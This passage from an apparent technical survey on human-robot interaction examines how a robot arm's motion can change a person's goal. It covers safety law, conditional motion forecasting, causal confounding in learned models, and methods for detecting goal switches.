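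A person can calmly switch from mug A to mug B because the arm is in the way, and a stress questionnaire would miss the change. Someone frightened of the arm can also still reach for A. Ling and colleagues' robot might react to the switch, since it also slows down when a person's head or eyes turn. But it is designed to slow down to avoid the hand and keep the person comfortable, regardless of which mug they had wanted.

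Slowing the arm down is usually good for comfort. As the blocking example shows, it isn't always good for leaving people's goals alone.

### A wrong part and a hot press

In one hypothetical case, a worker fastens brackets with bolts from tray A. The bolts in tray B have the same thread but are made of weaker steel and are meant for covers. A robot arm passes slowly over tray A, well clear of the worker's hand. The worker assumes the bolts are interchangeable and takes one from tray B. It fits, but the bracket breaks a few months later.

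Suppose workers fit the wrong bolt to 1% of brackets when the arm is still and 3% when it moves. At 500 brackets a day, the motion adds ten wrong bolts. If inspectors catch nine out of ten, one extra bad bracket leaves the factory every day.

Adapting to a robot is no more harmful in itself than adapting to a colleague, and people get in each other's way all the time without anyone treating it as a hazard. But a colleague leaning across tray A might notice the worker's hand going to tray B and say something, whereas the arm's software may contain no information about the trays at all. The arm also repeats the same motion hundreds of times a day, so even a small effect on each reach can regularly produce bad brackets.

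In the other case, a worker is about to fetch a housing from a rack when an arm swings towards it. Instead of waiting, the worker starts clearing a jam in a nearby heat press, which is still hot, and burns their hand. The arm never came within two metres of them. Walking to the press took them further from the arm, so the goal change made them safer if safety is measured by separation.

The safety guarantee in Li and colleagues would not cover this burn. Their planner keeps people safe with high probability, and stops the robot when it can't find a safe plan. The proof assumes that once the robot has stopped, people stay in the workspace and never injure themselves. That is reasonable if the robot is the only hazard, but not if the room also contains a hot press.

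The press should have had a guard, and fitting one is the obvious remedy, but the arm also affects how dangerous the press is. If whoever assessed the press assumed that workers would clear it once a day, and the arm's motion sends them there ten times a day, the assessment is out of date.

Road incidents can cause injuries without an impact. Benford and colleagues cite a study by Trump and Parkin of traffic incidents involving horses, in which 44.5% of the injuries came from incidents with no impact with the horse. This doesn't show how often robots cause such injuries, and a horse that bolts is not much like a worker who changes tasks. A closer parallel is research by Sanders, which they also cite, in which near misses made cyclists see cycling as riskier and do less of it.

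### Harmless switches and lost choices

Many goal changes do no harm, and some help. Someone who leaves mug A to the robot and takes an identical mug loses nothing. But much the same is true of contact. Li and colleagues built a robot that helps people dress. It has to work so close to the person's arm that avoiding all contact is nearly impossible, so they allowed gentle impacts and ruled out hard ones. A safety assessment could likewise ignore switches between identical mugs and focus on switches between bolts of different strength.

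Some of the remaining harm is only inefficiency. If the worker spots the wrong bolt and swaps it, the arm has delayed them by ten seconds, which is a matter for whoever manages productivity, but a broken bracket or a burnt hand is more serious.

A goal change can also be harmful when it causes no delay or injury. For example, someone with limited use of their hands might eat with the help of a robot arm. Whenever they are about to choose a dish, the arm starts moving towards the bowl that is easiest to grip, which is usually the soup. They go along with it and eat soup most days, though they would have chosen curry more often if the arm had waited. The meals are equally nutritious and the soup is quicker to serve, but the person has lost some control over what they eat.

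How much this matters depends on whose choice it was. On a production line, the employer often has good reason to decide which part comes next, so a worker may lose little if the arm's motion settles the order. At dinner, the decision belongs to the person eating. It also matters whether the person notices the arm's influence, because they can't object to a pattern they don't see. Someone who sees the arm head for the soup and decides that soup is fine has still made a choice.

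Some researchers have asked for a definition of safety that could include such cases. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggests that safe coordination can mean that robots don't influence people negatively or pursue their own objectives too selfishly. This is a proposal for future research, and the thesis deals mostly with avoiding collisions. Pandya (2025), in *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, wants robots to account for their influence on people, but the thesis still mainly aims to prevent physical harm.

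### When a goal change makes the robot's forecast wrong

A goal change can also lead to an ordinary collision. The controller in Lopez and colleagues relies on accurate forecasts of where the person's hand will be. A neural network makes these forecasts from the hand's recent positions alone, so they are marginal predictions and can't account for how the robot arm's next movement may change where the hand goes.

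Suppose a person is reaching for mug A, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.995 to that goal. Someone reaching for A would keep their hand away from B, so the forecast gives only a 0.5% chance of a hand above B. If the planner ignores places where that chance is below 1%, a threshold Bajcsy uses in some examples, it treats the space above B as free. It then plans to carry a plate close past A and over B. But if passing close to A makes half of people switch to B, the true chance of a hand there is about 50%, a hundred times the forecast. The forecast is too low because it ignores how the robot's motion affects the person's goal.

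In one demonstration by Bajcsy, a robot's confident but wrong prediction of a person's path led to a collision. In another, a quadcopter lowered its confidence in its forecast whenever the person's movements didn't fit it, and avoided her even when she turned unexpectedly. The quadcopter hadn't caused the turn, but a forecast based on the person's old goal fails in the same way whatever caused the change.

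A planner can avoid relying on the person's goals by preparing for every movement the person could make, but in one of Bajcsy's examples, a robot that did this had to leave the area entirely. Many robots also have a separate monitor that stops them when someone comes too close, which would prevent many of these collisions if the robot can brake in time.

Bad forecasts are a reason to take goal changes seriously. But the harm they cause is a collision, which existing safety rules already aim to prevent, so they don't require a new category of harm.

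### What machinery law covers

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive in 2027, defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and risk as a combination of the probability and degree of that harm. The burnt hand clearly counts as harm under this definition, but the unwanted soup doesn't, however often it happens. The weak bolt could count if the bracket injures someone when it breaks. But that person may be far from the robot's "danger zone", which the Regulation defines as the area in or around the machinery, so a manufacturer assessing the arm might never think of them.

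The Regulation covers more than contact. It requires designers to minimize psychological stress, to avoid letting the machine set the pace of work, and to build control systems that keep reasonably foreseeable human errors from leading to hazardous situations. None of these provisions mentions which object or task a worker chooses.

The rule on human errors comes closest to covering the hot press case, but it may not apply, because clearing a jam while an arm blocks the rack isn't obviously an error and may be what a sensible worker would do. The rule on the pace of work protects workers' control over how fast they work, but not over which task they do.

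Another provision requires machines that learn and act with some autonomy to communicate to operators, where relevant, what they are going to do and why. Legible motion is one way to do this, but it could make a worker give up on tray A sooner, as it did with the mugs.

CEN-CENELEC's *Signed, sealed, delivered* reports that the official request for new standards under the Regulation includes psychological stress and cognitive workload from working beside machines. However, a worker can take the wrong bolt without experiencing either.

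ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the part of ISO 10218 on installing robots, covers significant hazards from a robot's intended use and from specified misuse that the installer can reasonably foresee. In principle, an installer could include the hot press if they recognise that the arm sends people there. But the standard excludes healthcare, household robots and service robots that the public can use, and these are the settings where people have the strongest claim to make their own choices. The arm that serves soup is therefore not covered.

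*Redefining Safety in Light of Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) criticises the traditional focus on physical risks and urges policymakers to consider other effects on people. It proposes several further dimensions of safety, including societal ones. This broader definition could cover harm to a person's choices, though an installer would need more specific guidance to know what to check.

### What a hazard analysis would need

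A useful analysis has to estimate how likely the motion is to change someone's goal and how severe the result could be. It also needs to establish whether people can reverse the change and whether they would notice it in time. The answers differ widely between the hypothetical cases:

| Case | Severity | Chance to reverse it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak bolt | High if the bracket carries a load | Until the product leaves the factory | An inspector, perhaps |
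| Hot press | A burn | None once the hand touches the press | The worker, at once |
| Unwanted soup | Low each day, but it adds up | At the next meal | Perhaps nobody |

The likelihood of a wrong pick should be measured as the increase over a baseline, since workers sometimes pick up the wrong bolt without a robot's influence. Severity depends mostly on the objects. A motion that leads a worker to switch trays is harmless if both trays hold the same bolts, so analyzing the motion alone can't show how dangerous it is. Someone has to repeat the analysis when the contents of the trays change.

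A worker can take a long time to notice that their goal has changed when two tasks start the same way. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* gives the example of a chair and a stool, which have similar assembly steps. A worker who has switched from one to the other might find out only when the remaining parts don't fit. Noticing the cause also matters, because someone who sees that the bolt is wrong, but not that the arm led them to take it, will replace the bolt and may make the same mistake again.

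Finally, this effect can be measured well enough for a safety rule. A single wrong bolt doesn't prove that the arm changed the worker's goal, but a factory can compare how often workers use the wrong bolt when the arm moves and when it stays still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, it would need about 770 brackets under each condition, or about three days' work in total at 500 brackets a day. It would need more brackets if only a few workers took part, because each has their own habits.

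A general numerical limit, like the limits on force, would be much harder to justify, because the effect depends on the layout, the task and the person. A duty to assess goal changes in each workplace seems more realistic. The law already includes duties of this kind, since the Regulation requires designers to minimise psychological stress, which is also hard to measure.

The best remedy may not involve the robot's motion. The Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards through design where they can, then to add protective measures, and only then to warn users about the remaining risks. In the hypothetical cases, this order favours giving the weaker bolts a different thread so they don't fit the bracket, and putting a guard on the press. The case of the person who keeps getting soup is harder to fix. Making the bowls equally easy to grip might help, but otherwise the arm must not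 move until the person has chosen.

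## Predicting how a planned motion will affect a person's goal

To avoid changing someone's goal, a planner must predict, before the arm moves, which motions are likely to change it. Most models that forecast human motion can't make this prediction because they don't take the robot's plan as an input.

These marginal predictions are P(human motion | history), where the history is what has happened so far, while conditional predictions are P(human motion | history, robot plan). In the running example, a marginal model trained on an arm that heads for mug A half the time and otherwise stays still gives A a probability of 0.55. This is wrong for both plans, where the correct values are 0.3 and 0.8. More data of the same kind won't help, because 0.55 is the average of the two.

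A planner using this forecast overestimates the chance of meeting the person's hand at A. It also can't detect any influence the arm has on the person's goal, because the forecast is 0.55 whatever the arm does. *INTERACT* (Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with a person and a robot reaching for two objects on a shelf. If a marginal model gives the person an equal chance of taking either object, the robot may treat both as unsafe to reach for, even if the person would take whichever one it left.

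Some recent models take the robot's past motion as an input, but not its plan, so their predictions are still marginal, meaning they don't depend on what the robot plans to do next. *PrediFlow* (2025) uses the observed robot motion to correct a first forecast of the person's movement. In *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Lin and Cui (2026) measured how much the robot's past motion helps. On recordings of people working with a robot arm in a kitchen, adding it reduced their model's average error over the next second from 27.88 to 27.30 mm, or about 2%. Part of that reduction may come from the extra network modules in the version that used the robot's motion. Five of the seven other models they tested did worse with the robot's motion than without it.

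Robots may influence people more than these results suggest. Within a second, a person's movement depends mostly on what their body was already doing. An arm that has been resting between the mugs also has the same history whether it is about to reach for A or stay still.

### A model of goal changes written by hand

Conditional prediction became established in driving research, where data are plentiful. Tolstaya and colleagues trained their network on the equivalent of 18 years of continuous driving. Giving it one car's future path reduced the error in its forecasts for other cars by about 10%. No comparable record exists of people working beside robot arms, so Kedia and colleagues (2023) learned people's responses mostly from recordings of people working with each other. Pandya, Wang and colleagues instead wrote the responses as a formula in *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations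 via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2023).

Their person and robot share a set of possible goals. The person's next position depends on where both of them are, on the person's goal and on random noise. In the simulations, the person steers by

u = K(g − x_H) + (γ / d²)(x_H − x_R),

where g is the goal, x_H and x_R are the positions of the person and the robot, and d is the distance between them. (The first term also takes account of the person's velocity.) K sets the pull of the goal and γ the push away from the robot. The push is proportional to 1/d, so it doubles when the distance halves. It can cause a detour, but it leaves g unchanged.

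Goal changes come from a separate part of the model. The robot first estimates the person's earlier goal by ordinary Bayesian inference from their movements. Then, for each goal the robot could choose, it calculates where the person is likely to end up:

P(final goal | robot's goal) = Σ P(final goal | earlier goal, robot's goal) × P(earlier goal),

with the sum running over the possible earlier goals. The first probability inside the sum is proportional to exp(−β × cost), and the cost of a final goal is

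2 × (its distance from the person) − 0.9 × (its distance from the robot's goal) + 2 × (its distance from the earlier goal).

People in this model favour goals that are close to them and far from the robot's goal, and they dislike switching goals. Pandya and colleagues chose the weights for these preferences themselves.

Suppose the person's hand is equally far from both mugs, the robot's belief that they want A is 0.9, and β times the distance between the mugs is 1. If the arm goes for A, someone who wanted A sticks with it with probability 0.75, and someone who wanted B changes to A with probability 0.05. The forecast for A is

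0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.68.

If the arm goes for B instead, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.25, and the forecast for A is 0.88.

With these weights, the formula predicts that people will be very reluctant to switch. Someone who wants A is more likely to switch than to stay only if their hand is closer to B than to A by more than 55% of the distance between the mugs. If the mugs are 40 cm apart, that is 22 cm, and few people reaching for A will have their hand that much closer to B. The formula also uses the robot's goal instead of its whole plan, because calculating with every possible trajectory would take too long. It therefore gives the same forecast for a straight reach for A and a wide swing towards A, although the swing reveals the arm's goal sooner.

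### Choosing the robot's goal and path

Pandya and colleagues first tried to make the robot courteous by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the conditional forecast and the earlier belief. But the robot kept changing its own goal to stop the belief from changing. They replaced this with a simpler rule, under which the robot chooses the goal that makes the person most likely to keep their most probable current goal. In the mug example, the arm goes for B because the probability that the person keeps that goal is then 0.88, rather than 0.68.

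When the person seems undecided, meaning that their movements don't fit any goal well, the robot follows a different rule and influences them on purpose. It picks the goal that should give the team the shortest total travel distance, assuming the person responds as predicted.

The person may not yet know where the robot is going, and the path planner allows for this. It estimates the person's belief about the robot's goal and averages the forecasts accordingly. After the straight reach described earlier, the person's belief that the arm is going for A is 0.56, so the forecast for A is

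0.56 × 0.68 + 0.44 × 0.88 = 0.77.

After the wide swing, the person's belief is 0.86 and the forecast falls to 0.71. At this stage, the model distinguishes the two motions.

The planner samples possible goals from this forecast, simulates the person heading for each one, and counts how often the robot stays at least a minimum distance away. If that share is too low, the planner looks for a safer position nearby and steers the robot towards it. As a precaution, the simulated people do not try to avoid the robot. With a target of 90%, the controller kept the probability of safety above that level in simulation. The guarantee depends on the forecast being correct, so an error in predicting how the person's goal will change also weakens the protection against collisions.

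### Simulated people and real people disagree

Pandya and colleagues ran 100 simulated games of 30 seconds each, with three goals. Some simulated people never changed goals. The others tried to infer the robot's goal and took the nearest different one as soon as any robot goal reached a probability of 0.4, barely above the one in three they started with.

The researchers compared their robot with a naive one that went to its nearest goal and a reactive one that inferred the person's goal and went to the nearest of the other goals. They then tested all three with people, who moved an on-screen avatar with their hand to collect diamonds alongside a virtual robot. The analysis covers 21 people.

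| Robot | Simulated games in which the person changed goals | People's agreement that they often changed goals because of the robot (1 to 5) | Goals reached by real people and the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 61% | 3.7 | 18.9 |
| Reactive | 42% | 1.7 | 15.2 |
| Conditional | 18% | 2.7 | 17.1 |

The simulated goal-change figures cover only the people who could be swayed. A fourth robot, tested only in simulation, used a neural network trained on 3.5 million data points, or about 97 hours of simulated interaction. Goals changed in 17% of its games, only slightly better than with the handwritten formula. The formula's performance is impressive because it needs no training data, but the simulated people avoided the robot's goal much as the formula expects. The result shows that a planner can make good use of a roughly correct model of people, but it doesn't show that the formula's model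 is correct.

The human results cast doubt on the simulated ones. In simulation, the reactive robot caused goal changes more than twice as often as the conditional one, but real people reported significantly more goal changes with the conditional robot (p = 0.002). A plausible explanation is that the simulated people reacted to the slightest hint of the robot's goal, while real people who had made up their minds carried on. The conditional robot also deliberately led anyone who seemed undecided. The study did not measure people's goal changes directly, so the human results rely on self-reports.

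The naive robot led to the most reported goal changes but also the highest score, because people could easily predict it and work around it. A team's efficiency is therefore a poor measure of whether the robot left people's goals unchanged. People waited the least with the conditional robot, an average of 0.87 seconds before reaching for a goal, compared with 1.2 seconds with the reactive robot. The conditional robot was also the most popular, with 47% ranking it first.

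### Learning from people who work with people

Kedia and colleagues' model, InteRACT, learns from data how people respond. It predicts the positions of nine of a person's upper-body joints over the next second, using the past second of the person's and the robot's motion and the position the robot's gripper is due to reach one second ahead. The paper calls this predicted sequence of poses the person's "intent", but the object the person is reaching for must still be inferred from it.

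The researchers first trained the network to predict one person's movement given a second person's future pose. They used a large collection of single-person movements, combined into artificial pairs, and then 270 recordings of real pairs setting a table, handing over objects or cooking. Next, they replaced the second person with a robot arm and continued training on a much smaller set of human-robot recordings.

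A robot arm and a human body have different joints, so the network needs a way to treat their movements as equivalent. While recording the human-robot data, a hidden partner of sorts supplied the link: a second person controlled the arm with their own hand, and motion capture recorded them too. Each robot pose therefore came with a matching human pose. The network turns every pose into a list of numbers, and an extra training penalty,

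1 − cos(angle between the robot's list and the human's list),

pushes matching poses towards the same representation. The penalty is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The human-robot data consist of 217 episodes, each lasting 3 to 15 seconds. In 135 of them, the robot reached for one of two objects in a cabinet. When it reached for the object near the person, the person waited. Otherwise, both reached at once. The remaining episodes involved moving objects from a table to a cart (55) or picking up objects from a tabletop (27).

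InteRACT predicted people's positions one second ahead more accurately than the marginal models in all three tasks, and the matching penalty improved it further. A network trained only on the human-robot episodes did much worse, so the recordings of people clearly helped. The paper charts these errors but doesn't list exact values. Only a tenth of the episodes were used for testing, including about three from the tabletop task. Kedia and colleagues tested the forecasts on recorded human movement but hadn't yet used them to plan a robot's motion.

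The person's response in the cabinet task is also unusually easy to predict, because waiting for the robot or taking the other object seems to have been part of the procedure. The results show that a network can learn such a convention, but they do not show how often people would give up an object they had wanted.

### Turning two forecasts into an influence estimate

A conditional model can estimate influence before the robot moves. From the same history, the planner makes one forecast for the candidate motion and another for the reference motion, then measures the difference. In the example based on Pandya and colleagues' formula, the forecasts for A are 0.68 and 0.88, so the robot going for A instead of B has an estimated influence of 0.2.

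The forecasts with and without the robot's planned motion should come from the same model, or the difference between them may partly reflect two models' different errors. Tolstaya and colleagues trained one network to make both by leaving out the other car's future path in 5% of the training examples. Comparing a forecast with what the person actually did is riskier. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) forecasts a driver's behaviour without the robot car and attributes any deviation from that forecast to the robot. The paper acknowledges that the driver may be braking because of someone three cars ahead.

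If a model forecasts paths, the planner should identify the goal each path leads to before comparing plans. Suppose the model samples 100 possible hand paths for each plan. If 80 end at mug A when the robot's arm is still and 30 do when it reaches, the estimated influence on the person's goal is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Comparing the paths directly doesn't distinguish a change of goal from a detour to the same goal. For example, the score in *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* reduces to the distance between the average paths with and without the robot car. Applied to the mugs, it could give a wide detour to mug A the same score as a switch to mug B.

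In large driving datasets, too, a change in someone's predicted path doesn't necessarily mean a change in their goal. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared marginal and conditional forecasts for pairs of road users. The divergence between the two forecasts exceeded 10 for 73% of pairs in a dataset chosen for its interactions, and for 48% in the standard dataset. One road user's path therefore often helps to predict another's, but most drivers who brake for someone keep the same destination.

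*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* favours the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. Its scores correlated at more than 0.82 with a model of people's judgements about which scenes were interactive. For shared workspaces, a planner could replace physical distance with the harm of each switch between goals. Moving half the probability from one mug to an identical one would then add no penalty, while moving it from strong bolts to weak ones would add a large one.

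### Forecasting the motion that actually happens

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made conditional forecasts easier to use in planning. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the paths of surrounding road users for each path a robot car might take. The model needs only a rough version of the car's path, so a planner can compare options before working out the details.

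A safety controller may slow or redirect a robot's planned motion before the robot carries it out. In the earlier blocking example, the person waits if the arm passes mug A at full speed but takes mug B if the arm passes at half speed. A forecast based on the full-speed motion therefore misses the goal change if the safety controller slows the arm.

The controller in *CARE* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts every candidate command for safety, then forecasts the person's response to each adjusted command. It drives a wheeled robot that carries a load while following a person and sometimes has to leave the person's route to get around an obstacle. The researchers compared it with a method that forecast the response to a single default command and reused that forecast for all the alternatives. Over 300 simulated episodes with each method, separate forecasts reduced the simulated person's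 average waiting time from 0.81 to 0.38 seconds and raised the success rate from 97.67% to 98.67%, or three more episodes. The team also ran the controller on a real robot, but only as a demonstration.

CARE forecasts the person's speed and whether they walk, slow down, wait or resume. It holds their heading fixed, so it can predict that someone will wait for the robot but not that they will give up and go somewhere else. In the mug example, a similar model could predict how long the person waits for mug A, but not that they take mug B instead.

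### Why an accurate forecast can be wrong about causes

A conditional model learns which human and robot motions occur together. In most recordings, the robot, or whoever controls it, is also responding to the person, so these patterns don't by themselves show what the robot's motion causes.

Suppose the arm has no effect on anyone, and 80% of people take A whatever it does. During recording, a considerate operator sends the arm to A in only 10% of the cases where the person is going for A, but in 90% of the cases where they are going for B. Among the recordings in which the arm goes to A, the share of people who take A is

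(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31.

When the arm stays still, the share is 0.97. A model that learned these figures would estimate an influence of 0.67, although the true influence is zero.

Including the person's past motion helps because it shows the model some of what the operator saw, but it can't solve the whole problem because the operator keeps responding after the forecast begins. InteRACT may have this weakness. An operator controlled its arm, and in the cart task the arm had to wait if the person moved first. The network receives the arm's position at the end of the one-second period it is predicting, so some of its advantage over marginal models could come from the operator's reactions to the person rather than the person's reactions to the arm.

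Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, show how forecasting a human's behaviour conditional on the robot's plan can cause a crash. Two simulated cars are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is going at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5, so the robot would normally give way, but it plans to accelerate hard instead. The conditional forecast is that the human always yields and the cars never collide. But when the robot carries out the plan, the human sometimes doesn't yield, or starts braking much later than forecast. The forecast is based on ordinary behaviour, where a slower car speeds up like this mainly when the other is already giving way, so the acceleration is more a sign of yielding than a cause of it.

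A planner needs a forecast of the form P(human motion | history, do(robot plan)), where "do" means the robot carries out the plan regardless of how the person responds. Tang and colleagues propose a partial test of whether a forecast meets this requirement. People can't react to something that hasn't happened yet, so a forecast for the next two seconds shouldn't depend on what the robot does after that.

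The researchers used recordings of real driving to run the test on Trajectron++, an existing network that forecasts traffic. They split the robot car's six-second plan into three two-second parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. The last four seconds of the plan accounted for about 39% of the reduction in average position error, so the network was using information that the other drivers couldn't have had. When the researchers blocked the connection responsible, this contribution fell to almost nothing.

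Tang and colleagues also found that models with the fault can get better scores on ordinary accuracy measures. The original network scored 13.4% better than a marginal one on how probable it made the true path, while the corrected network scored only 4.8% better. Choosing between them on that score would therefore favor the original network, which is less suitable for planning.

The test needs adjusting when a robot announces its plan, for instance by lighting up the mug it is about to take, because people can then respond to a motion before it happens. Pandya and colleagues' formula doesn't learn the effect of the robot's goal from recordings, so a considerate operator can't distort the predicted effect, but the prediction is then only as realistic as the chosen weights.

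The most reliable remedy is to have the robot choose its motions at random while researchers collect the data. In the example with the considerate operator, 80% of people would then take A whether the arm moved or not, so the data would no longer show a false influence. Tang and colleagues note that experiments on real roads are expensive and dangerous, but random reaches by a slow arm over a table with two mugs should be much easier to justify.

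Even then, a model may fail on motions unlike those in its data. A planner makes this worse because it searches for the plan with the best forecast and may find one that looks good only because the forecast is wrong. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate check that detects unfamiliar plans and keeps the planner from relying on forecasts for them.

### Rare switches and changing people

Goal changes are probably rare in most recordings. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* found that fewer than 10% of the scenes in a widely used driving dataset involved significant interaction, let alone a change of goal. If people change goals in 2% of recorded reaches, researchers would need about 5,000 reaches to collect 100 examples, and a model that never predicts a change would be right 98% of the time. Average errors in joint position can hide this failure completely.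 A fairer test would score the model separately on reaches in which the person changed goals.

People also respond differently to the same motion. If half of them always leave A to the arm and half never do, a forecast of 0.5 matches the group average but is wrong for every individual. The forecast ignores differences between people, much as marginal prediction ignores the robot's plan. Pandya and colleagues used the same weights for stubborn and easily swayed people, but suggest that future work adjust the weights during the interaction.

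These adjustments would have to continue for as long as people work with the robot, because using the forecasts to plan its motion can make them out of date. Suppose the arm starts to avoid A whenever the person might want it. After a few weeks, the person may come to expect the arm to give way, and keep reaching for A even when it occasionally heads there. The old forecast of 0.3 would then be too low, and a planner that still used it would choose motions as if the person's hand would be somewhere else.

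## Detecting a goal change and finding its cause

When a person's hand turns from mug A towards mug B, their goal may have changed, or they may be reaching around the robot arm to get to A. Watching the hand for longer usually shows which mug the person wants now, but determining whether the arm caused a change requires comparison with a baseline.

### A belief that allows for switching

A robot that assumes a fixed goal is slow to recognise a switch, and the delay grows with the time it has spent watching the person pursue the first goal. In the earlier mug example, suppose each movement towards a mug is three times as likely when the person wants that mug. After ten movements towards A, the robot must see eleven towards B before it rates B as the more likely goal.

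The usual remedy is to assume that the person may switch at every step. In *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021), the person keeps their goal with probability 1 − Δ, and the other goals share the remaining Δ equally. With two mugs, the robot adjusts its belief before each new observation:

new P(A) = (1 − Δ) × P(A) + Δ × P(B).

If Δ is 0.05, the belief in A levels off at about 0.97, however long the person moves towards A. If the person then switches to B, the first three movements towards B lower the belief in A to 0.81, 0.54 and 0.28. B becomes the more likely goal after the third, whether the person had been heading for A for ten steps or a hundred. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (2021) gets the same effect by mixing a small uniform probability into the belief at each step. With two goals,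 a mixing weight of 0.1 is equivalent to a Δ of 0.05.

A larger Δ helps the robot detect a switch sooner but also makes false detections more likely. At 0.2, a single movement towards B lowers the belief in A from its maximum of 0.89 to 0.48, so a person whose hand briefly swings wide around the arm already appears to have changed goals. Δ also stays the same whether the arm is parked or heading straight for A, although a switch should be more likely when it is heading for A.

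### Deciding which past actions still count

In a longer task, the robot also has to work out which of the person's earlier actions are still relevant to their new goal. For example, someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad and then decides to make stew can still use the vegetables. If the robot considers everything the person has done, actions that served only the old goal will mislead it, but if it considers only the latest action, it loses useful evidence.

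Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, deal with this by keeping several guesses about which actions count. Their robot takes turns with a person in a kitchen. It has a list of 30 recipes and a "policy bank", which holds many of the orders in which a cook could carry out the steps. It then works as follows:

1. The robot keeps up to three candidate sequences. Each is a subset of the person's past actions that could all belong to one recipe. It adds every new action to all of them.
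2. It checks each candidate against the policy bank. While at least one still fits a recipe, the robot assumes that the goal hasn't changed. If none fits, it infers a switch.
3. After a switch, it ranks the person's past actions by how many recipes use them. It drops the least general ones first, until the rest fit a single recipe together with the latest action.
4. It plans its own next action from each of these new candidates.

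Suppose someone fetches berries, turns on the blender for a smoothie and then pours yogurt into a glass. If no recipe in the bank contains all three actions, the robot infers a switch. Dropping the blender step leaves the berries and the yogurt, which fit a parfait. A classifier trained on 300,000 recipe sequences then turns the remaining actions into a new belief. (On test sequences, it named the right recipe 86.8% of the time.)

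To choose its next action, the robot builds a planning tree for each candidate sequence, alternating between its own actions and the person's. Each tree extends three actions ahead and includes only the five most likely actions at each point. The robot's actions score higher if they would help with more of the recipes that are still plausible. If fetching a glass helps with six of them and fetching pasta helps with one, the robot fetches the glass. Since nobody may repeat an action, the robot gradually uses up the actions that fit many recipes. The person is left with actions that fit only a few, and these reveal the new goal.

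Ghose and colleagues tested the method on all 870 possible switches from one recipe to another, three times each, with simulated people. Some never switched, some switched once at a random point, and some switched and made a mistake at 10% of their steps. They mainly compared the method with Recursive Bayesian, which allows for switching but uses only a short history of actions. They used the other two methods, which were built for fixed goals, as reference points.

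When the simulated people switched goals, the new method found the right recipe sooner than the other methods, stopped making wrong guesses earlier and wasted fewer steps. When they didn't switch, the new method and Recursive Bayesian both made their last wrong guess around the midpoint of the task. The paper presents these results only as charts. They don't show how much of the improvement came from sorting past actions and how much from choosing revealing actions, since Recursive Bayesian does neither.

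The only evidence from people is one demonstration, in which one of the researchers switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The new method detected the change as soon as the yogurt went into the glass, while Recursive Bayesian had difficulty doing so until the final step. The method doesn't require people to announce their goals, but in these cooking experiments the person said each action aloud so that the robot could recognise it.

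The check against the policy bank can't detect a switch while the old and new recipes still share every action, and it can take a mistake for a switch. A task averages 28.7 steps, of which the person takes about 14, so someone who errs 10% of the time has a 77% chance of making at least one mistake. The simulated people switched goals at random, so by design the robot had no influence on their goals, and the test didn't require the robot to find a cause.

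### Tracking what people want from the robot

People can also change their minds about how to work with a robot. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, built a system that tracks this preference along with the person's immediate goal. In their task, a person lined up four pairs of wire connectors and a robot arm pushed each pair together. When a push failed, the person could guide the arm by hand to the right place.

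The system tracks which place the hand is heading for and, one level up, whether the person is working independently or reaching for the arm. Evidence from the hand's movement updates the higher-level belief, which then adjusts the probabilities of the places. At both levels, the system gives an intention a 0.99 chance of staying the same from one update to the next. At 30 updates a second, this implies that an intention lasts about 3.3 seconds on average.

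Because this belief is so sensitive, the robot treats a place as the one the person is working on only if the place's probability stays above 0.8 for two seconds. If the robot infers that the person wants to guide it, it moves its arm towards their hand and switches to a second tree of intentions to check the inference. If the hand heads for one of the fixed places instead, the arm goes back to work.

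Ten people tried two versions of the system, with and without this check, and two simpler alternatives:

| System | Completion time | Failed assemblies per trial | Energy the person spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pushes by itself | 103 s | 1.84 | Not applicable |
| Person guides the arm throughout | 64 s | 0 | 31.8 J |
| Tracking without the check | 171 s | 0 | 13.4 J |
| Tracking with the check | 167 s | 0 | 8.9 J |

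Tracking was the slowest approach, partly because people stopped to fix failed pushes that the robot would have left uncorrected when working alone. In 54 of the 116 trials with tracking, the robot responded at least once to a request for guidance that the person hadn't made or had abandoned. In those trials, people spent 9.3 J with the check and 20.5 J without it. They also rated the robot's understanding of how they wanted to interact at 4.7 out of 5 with the check and 3.7 without it.

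A false detection makes the arm move towards someone who doesn't want it, which one participant described as an unsafe situation. A motion like that could easily make someone abandon the connector they were about to line up.

The system couldn't attribute a goal change to the arm. Huang and colleagues assume that the person chooses goals independently of the robot's actions, but in their own task, people reach for the arm largely because its last push failed. The system can track that change of intention well, but its model treats the change as random.

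### How many switches the motion caused

Suppose people who set out for mug A switch to B in 10% of trials when the arm stays still and in 30% when it moves. Out of 100 trials with a moving arm, 30 end in a switch, and about ten of those would have happened anyway. The motion caused the other 20, so its share is

(0.3 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 2/3.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity, which here is the chance that someone who switched goals beside the moving arm would have kept their goal beside a still one. They show that the formula is exact if the trials with and without motion are comparable and the motion never prevents a switch.

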